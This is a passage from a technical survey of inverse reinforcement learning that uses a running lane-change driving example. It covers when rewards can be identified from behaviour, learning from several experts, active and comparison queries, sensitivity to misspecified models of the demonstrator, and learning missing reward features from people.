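The observer knows every term on the right side of the third line except v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and under that reward the agent follows the observed policy and has v as its value function.

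The endless three-lane road has seven state-action pairs, three in the middle lane and two in each outer lane. The policy gives four independent probabilities, so three unknowns remain, one for each lane. One of these unknowns is the harmless constant. Any two rewards that fit the policy differ by v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for some function v, which is shaping averaged over the next state. Shaping is the only ambiguity for this kind of agent. The reward is much more ambiguous for a driver who always takes a best action, as the wedge of feasible weights showed.

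Now suppose the observer also has the policy π̃ of an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor γ̃ or different transitions T̃. Both policies must give the same f, so

λ log(π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + ṽ(s).

The left side is known. This gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the condition

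w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. In that case the equations determine a value function up to a constant, and the third line above then gives the reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both policies.

Two different discount factors are enough on the three-lane road. Let D be the difference in w between any two lanes, and D̃ the same difference in w̃. The car can reach every lane from the middle one, so comparing its actions there gives γD = γ̃D̃. Comparing the action "stay" in different lanes gives (1 − γ)D = (1 − γ̃)D̃. Adding the two equations gives D = D̃, and since γ and γ̃ differ, D must be zero.

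Cao and colleagues also tested the result numerically, with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. A reward fitted only to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was clearly wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error. In practice, the two environments also have to differ enough. If the equations barely distinguish two value functions, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

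Sometimes one environment is enough. Cao and colleagues extend a theorem from *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to drives that end after a fixed number of decisions, with a known final reward and an otherwise unchanging reward function. The last decision depends only on immediate rewards, while the one before it also depends on which lane the car will be in next. Comparing the two separates the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. The lane-change car meets their conditions because it can stay in the middle lane or reach either outer lane in one move, and two decisions would suffice. Shaping can be detected here because the drive ends before the additions cancel. In the example above, a car that moved left and stayed there would collect 0.729 from those additions over three decisions.

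But the theorem applies only to a driver who takes every action with nonzero probability. The left car always goes left, so its recordings don't provide the small probabilities of other actions that the calculation needs.

### Checking whether two environments are enough

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on a single matrix. The matrix is built by placing I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, then stacking the results for all actions. Here I is the identity matrix and each T holds that action's transition probabilities. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1. For the three-lane road with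 two discount factors, the rank is 5, which equals 2|S| − 1, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 random problems with 18 states, and the rank was always 35, as identification requires. On a grid of 100 squares, two levels of random movement were enough for identification, as were two discount factors.

They also prove that if part of the state changes on its own, unaffected by the agent's actions or by the rest of the state, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. For example, suppose a lorry comes and goes regardless of what the car does. Adding 5 to every reward while the lorry is on the road, whichever lane the car is in, does not change how any two policies compare. This ambiguity does not affect predictions of the car's behaviour, but it would matter if someone used the reward to decide whether lorries should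 be on the road.

Predicting behaviour on a new road does not require identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with experts' behaviour in two environments gives an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. In a grid with changing wind, which the agent cannot influence, the reward stayed ambiguous however many experts they added, but after four experts the recovered reward produced the right policy for new wind patterns.

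Their last example is a model of a company choosing how much to invest, with 400 states and productivity shocks outside its control. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the weights became exactly identifiable, because the restriction excludes rewards such as the lorry bonus. Such a restriction is safe only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The driver with the left exit is an example of how it fails when the true reward is not.

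All of these theorems require the observer to know the probability of every action in every state, the agent's rule for choosing, and its value of λ. Feature expectations alone would not be enough. Finding the wedge for the lane-change car required only the feature expectations μ and the assumption that the driver takes a best route.

### Choosing the next task

If the learner can choose the driver's next task, it can search for the weights. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into an unknown part that stays the same in every task, such as a driver's courtesy towards pedestrians, and a known part specific to each task, such as a reward for parking successfully.

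On the empty road, the known part could be a bonus b for each lane change. The driver changes lane if w₁ + b is positive and stays put if it is negative. Suppose the learner knows only that w₁ is between −1 and 1, and the true value is −0.2:

1. With no bonus, the driver stays, so w₁ is at most 0.
2. With a bonus of 0.5, the driver changes lane, so w₁ is at least −0.5.
3. With a bonus of 0.25, the driver changes lane, so w₁ is at least −0.25.
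4. With a bonus of 0.125, the driver stays, so w₁ is at most −0.125.

Each task halves the range, so seven are enough to find w₁ to within 0.01. The bonus also fixes the scale of the weights, which can't be determined just by watching the driver. Amin and colleagues run this search for all states at once. They design an environment in which the person either stays in a state or moves to a reference state with a reward of zero, so each demonstration gives one comparison per state. The number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

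Usually the learner cannot choose its tasks. In the second version of the problem, it proposes a policy for each task it is given, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights still possible, and it plans with the weights at the centre. Each correction shows that the true weights lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d features, it makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, a limit of about 48 for two features and ε = 0.1.

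This bound limits the number of mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner finds the right reward. If every task uses the same road, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about the weights. Amin and colleagues' method is easier to apply to the lane-change car because it requires only the person's state frequencies or feature expectations, not the whole policy. But it still cannot distinguish the left route from the right, because both have the same μ. If the learner goes right when the driver's exit is on the left, the driver's correction rules out no weights, and the learner can repeat the mistake.

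In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can choose only among a fixed set of environments, such as a driving simulator with different road conditions. They assume a maximum entropy expert and a reward that is linear in known features. For each environment, they calculate how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward weights moved in each direction. If moving the weights in some direction would not change the behaviour at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part of the reward.

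The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to give the most information about what is still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments is proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

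### Keeping every feasible reward

Often the driver can't be observed on a second road. An alternative is *partial identification*, which means keeping the whole set of feasible rewards and basing the decision on all of it. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prefer to average over the set, arguing that picking an arbitrary reward from it is too optimistic and that guarding against the worst case, as in their other 2025 paper, can be too cautious.

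A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward, or *centroid*, has the lowest average loss. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each reward. For the lane-change car on its original road, an observer could set the stuck weight to −1 and treat every feasible w₁ as equally plausible, which gives an average w₁ of about −1.09. Another observer could treat every direction in the wedge as equally plausible, which gives an average proportional to (−0.38, −1). When the car is behind the lorry with one decision left, it stays under the first average and leaves under the second.

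Lazzati and Metelli prove that the common choice of giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the expert is observed. They construct a different weighting that treats all deterministic policies equally in the expert's environment. For an optimal expert, its centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in the states the expert visited. For a maximum causal entropy expert who can visit every state, the centroid is log π(a | s).

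Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward, if the assumed model of the expert is right. The method also needs little data. If the expert visits 20 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 per recording, 60 sufficiently long recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

The centroid is less useful in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on 10 by 10 grids in which the second grid reversed the effect of every arrow, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies favoured the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited, which is correct only if the expert valued the actions themselves rather than where they led. In the lane-change example, if the state records whether a lorry is ahead, the left car never visits the empty-road states. Their algorithm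 then gives every action in those states the same reward, so the planner has no basis for choosing between staying and moving.

Feasible sets can also combine evidence from people who drive imperfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. For each demonstrator, it keeps every reward under which the shortfall is within ε, then intersects the resulting sets. If the stuck weight is −1 and the left car's driver may fall short by up to 0.1, w₁ can lie between −2.81 and 0.585, slightly wider than the range of −2.71 to 0.526 when no shortfall is allowed.

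The paper gives two guarantees for the combined set, both assuming that the declared limits are true. The first is that if some mixture of the demonstrators has state-action frequencies close to the optimal policy's, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward in the set. The second requires enough variety among the demonstrators for their limits to rule out each seriously wrong reward, but none of them has to be close to optimal.

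A test on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts illustrates the second guarantee. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared detours.

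A second test used a language model and five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy. To choose among the rewards left in the set, the method maximises the gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be worse. The method also needs the declared limits as input. If nobody knows them, the paper suggests tuning them by trial and error, which weakens the guarantees.

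### When the model of the driver is wrong

All these methods infer the reward by reversing an assumed rule for how the driver chooses. Suppose a driver with weights (−2, −1) has a discount factor of 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9. The driver stays behind the lorry because the total penalty for staying is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, which is less than the penalty of 2 for changing lanes. The observer calculates the penalty for staying as 2.71 and concludes that the penalty for a lane change must be at least that large, mistaking the driver's impatience for a stronger dislike of changing lanes.

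In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

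In the maximum entropy form, the difference in value between two actions is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a driver's preferences alone would produce one swerve onto the hard shoulder in a million opportunities, but inattention raises the rate to one in 10,000. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, but the inferred value of swerving rises by λ log 100, or about 4.6λ.

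Some errors are less serious. If the observer gets λ wrong by the same factor everywhere, the formula for f multiplies the whole reward by that factor, which preserves the ranking of policies. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds when the assumed model is wrong, but with an extra loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under that model. To use this result, an observer needs an independent reason to believe that the shortfall is small.

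Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine both a person's reward and their rule for choosing actions, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A driver who maximises reward with weights (−0.2, −1) changes lanes when stuck behind the lorry and stays in lane on an empty road. A driver with weights (0.2, 1), which reward being stuck, does the same if they always choose the action with the lowest reward. The two explanations are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour on every road, so observing more driving cannot separate them. Rejecting the second requires an assumption about how people choose, which the recordings cannot provide.

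## Asking the demonstrator which difference matters

The driver of the left car may be able to say why they went left, which recordings of the car cannot show. In a *comparison query*, the observer shows the driver two possible drives and asks which is better. The drives can be hypothetical, so the observer can ask about a road with an exit on the other side without waiting for the driver to travel there.

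### Left or right?

People answer such questions with occasional mistakes. Under the usual logistic model, the probability that the driver prefers drive A to drive B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·μ(A) − w·μ(B)))).

Asking the driver to choose between two routes can reveal a weight that the left car's route does not determine. Suppose the options are to stay behind the lorry throughout or to leave at the last decision. A driver with weights (−0.2, −1) prefers leaving with probability 66%, and one with weights (−2, −1) with probability 31%, although both would drive the left car's route.

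Now suppose the learner asks the demonstrator, "left or right?" With the two original features, the drives tie under any weights, so the model predicts an even split. Seven straight answers of "left" then have a probability of (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or less than 1%, under all weights, so the answers do not favour any weights over others. A learner that only updates its weights would therefore leave them unchanged. To notice the problem, it would also have to check how well its best weights predict the answers.

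With a left-lane feature worth 0.5 per step, going left is worth 1.355 more than going right. The predicted probability that the driver answers "left" rises to 79%, and the probability of seven "left" answers in a row rises to 20%, about 26 times as high as before. Seven "left" answers in a row are therefore good evidence of a missing feature if the driver considers each question separately. The observer should still vary which drive comes first, in case the driver always picks the first one.

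Like slack in maximum margin planning, the demonstrator's run of answers is a sign that a feature is missing, but it does not show which one. For example, "prefers the left lane" and "needs the left exit" predict the same answers as long as the exit stays on the left.

| Driver | Exit on the left | Exit on the right | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the left lane | Left | Left | Left |
| Needs the exit | Left | Right | No preference |
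| Says "left" to break ties | Left | Left | Left |

To separate the first driver from the third, the observer can add a disadvantage to going left, such as getting stuck at the third step, which is a loss of 0.81. A driver who chose left only to break a tie would now choose right, while one who gains 0.5 per step in the left lane would still be better off on the left by 0.545. However, the observer can only run these tests after thinking of the explanations. For example, nobody would ask a question with the exit moved unless they suspected that the exit mattered.

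### Why a learner might never ask

Many systems choose their own queries, often by *information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For "left or right?" with the original features, both are one bit, so the gain is zero. If the feature list is assumed to be complete, information gain therefore gives no reason to include this question, the only one that would reveal the missing feature.

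An older rule, volume removal, picks the query whose answer is expected to rule out the most probability over the possible weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves that showing the person identical drives is an optimal query under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. Either answer halves the score of every set of weights, which counts as progress under the rule even though the relative scores stay the same. "Left or right?" would also be optimal, but it would rank no higher than the query with identical drives.

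### A driving study with one learned feature

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used comparison queries to learn a feature that nobody had specified. Fifteen licensed drivers saw pairs of simulated drives on a three-lane road, where another car moves from the right lane to the middle. From each pair, they chose the drive they would want a robot-driven car to follow.

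Four hand-coded features measured distance from the nearest lane centre, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The first has the same value at the centre of every lane, so it cannot represent a preference for the left lane. The fifth feature was the output of a small neural network whose inputs were the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed.

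Each driver answered 100 queries that depended on earlier answers, and then 75 standard ones. Katz and colleagues trained the network on 70 of the first 100 answers, used the other 30 to select the best training runs, and tested it on the 75 standard queries. The extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was driver 3. The hand-coded features already predicted this driver's answers better than anyone else's.

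With the hand-coded features alone, the best drive was almost identical for everyone except one person who had often chosen driving backwards. Adding the learned feature also made the best drives differ between drivers, and all except driver 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

The network could still learn only from its inputs. For driver 1, its output was highest just to the left of the other car, but was the same ahead of that car as behind it, because the network received only the distance between the two cars. After the researchers added an input that distinguished ahead from behind, its output showed that driver 1 preferred to be in front. Similarly, a network that receives the car's position but not the exit's could learn that a driver goes left, but it would represent someone heading for the exit as someone who likes the left lane.

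Katz and colleagues also selected the 100 queries using only the hand-coded features, so the selection did not target differences that those features missed. They suggest alternating between learning features and choosing queries.

### Teaching a missing feature by hand

A person who knows what is missing can teach it separately from the reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, developed a way to do this with a robot arm that carries a cup near a laptop. If the arm goes the wrong way, the person pushes it, and the robot checks whether its features can explain the push:

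1. It calculates how the push changes the features of its planned path.
2. It finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. It computes a confidence score, which is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes.
4. If the score is above a threshold, it adjusts its weights. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach a new feature.

If the lane-change car is about to move right and the driver steers it left instead, neither of the original features changes. The gentlest push with the same effect on them is therefore no push at all, so the features explain none of the driver's effort and the score is low. A clumsy push would also lower the score, so a low score does not prove that a feature is missing.

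The person teaches the feature with *feature traces*, movements along which the feature steadily decreases. For closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The person doesn't have to assign numbers to the feature, because any two states in a trace form a comparison in which the earlier state has more of it. By default, the method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Ten 31-state traces give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the same logistic formula, with feature values in place of rewards.

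A driver could teach the exit feature with traces that start at the exit and move away from it. But if the exit is in the same place in every trace, the network may learn that place instead. To teach a laptop feature that would work wherever the laptop was, Bobu and colleagues moved the laptop between traces and collected 40 traces instead of 20.

In the first experiment, an expert taught six features on a real arm, and the researchers measured the errors at 10,000 arm positions, many far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. A feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more, and the network learned only its general shape. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much more accurate than untrained networks and did not differ significantly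 from an expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could miss a real difference.

The researchers then gave the robot two features, left out a third that mattered, and compared their method with a maximum entropy method that learned a neural network reward from demonstrations. Teaching the missing feature gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data. This held even when the features came from novices and the maximum entropy method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot started with no features and had to learn them all from the novices, their method had no reliable advantage.

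The participants all had technical backgrounds and were told which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can work out for themselves what the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues add that a feature like comfort may be too abstract to demonstrate by moving the robot's arm.

### Demonstrations meant to inform

The methods in earlier sections mostly assume that the expert drives as if nobody were watching. A driver who knows that a learner is watching might choose a worse drive that teaches the learner more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

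In their example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49:

1. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.
2. One of each is worth 1.00. The robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

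The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a grid where the reward was a weighted sum of three or ten features. The robot learned with the maximum entropy method. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to bring the features of the demonstration closer to those the robot would expect under the true weights. In an example with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, instructive demonstrations significantly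 reduced the robot's loss of reward, the error in its predicted behaviour and the error in the inferred reward, compared with expert demonstrations.

A driver with no preference between left and right could do something similar, without losing anything, by going left on one drive and right on the next. If the learner has a left-lane feature, this pair of drives shows that the side does not matter, whereas two left-hand drives would suggest a preference. But if the learner has only the original two features, mirrored drives still score the same, so no choice of demonstration can teach it about the exit.

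The simulated demonstrator also knew exactly how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both sides to follow a coordinated strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the theory could help train people to teach robots. They expect experienced users to give demonstrations that speed up learning. If a robot assumes the person is teaching in this way when they are just driving normally, it could read meaning into choices that have none.

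### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Evidence from a real robot suggests that people may need help to teach well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies features that people care about but demonstrate poorly. In its model, the probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention the person gives it. If the product is near zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person doesn't care about the feature or was concentrating on something else. The robot asks about features that vary widely across demonstrations.

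Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. They knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid people. The robot already had demonstrations that neglected one goal, and it asked for new ones in one of three ways. The results table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where the full range of possible rewards is 1.

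| Request | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot first showed what it had learned | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The changes are small, but the advantage of naming the feature over either alternative is statistically significant. People who knew the goals and had watched the robot's current behaviour still did not reliably give the demonstrations it needed. Part of the advantage may come from the learning step, since a robot that has named a feature can give the new demonstrations more influence over that feature's weight. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result does not test whether it can identify that feature itself.

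The same researchers then replaced the extra demonstrations with comparison queries. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses queries by information gain, which focuses them on the poorly taught features. In simulation, this method beat the standard approach by 13.0% on average after five queries. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and an explanation of what to focus on improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together.

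A drawback of the explanations is that someone who attends to only one feature gives no information about how that feature trades off against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. The method also needs a list of candidate features. A robot could detect that it had learned too little about the left lane if that lane was on its list, but it would not detect an exit that was missing from the list.

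### Corrections in ordinary language

The driver could also say, "Stay left, my exit is there." *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the feature list after such a correction. FLEX adds a feature if no existing one captures the correction, broadens features that are too specific, and removes irrelevant ones. For example, after "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then determine the feature weights.

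The researchers tested FLEX, using GPT-4o, on seven small navigation problems whose feature lists were wrong in different ways. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the list needed only an addition, but 0.59 when it needed a broader feature. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm over five rounds. FLEX learned the intended reward from their corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

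This comes closest to solving the problem of the left exit, because the driver's sentence gives the reason, which is missing from the recordings. A feature for closeness to the exit would still give the right answer if the exit moved. But FLEX has to infer how widely a reason applies, and the experiments used preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The paper reports that the language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. If a driver said only "stay left", a language model might reasonably infer that an exit was coming up, which would be wrong if the driver just liked the view.
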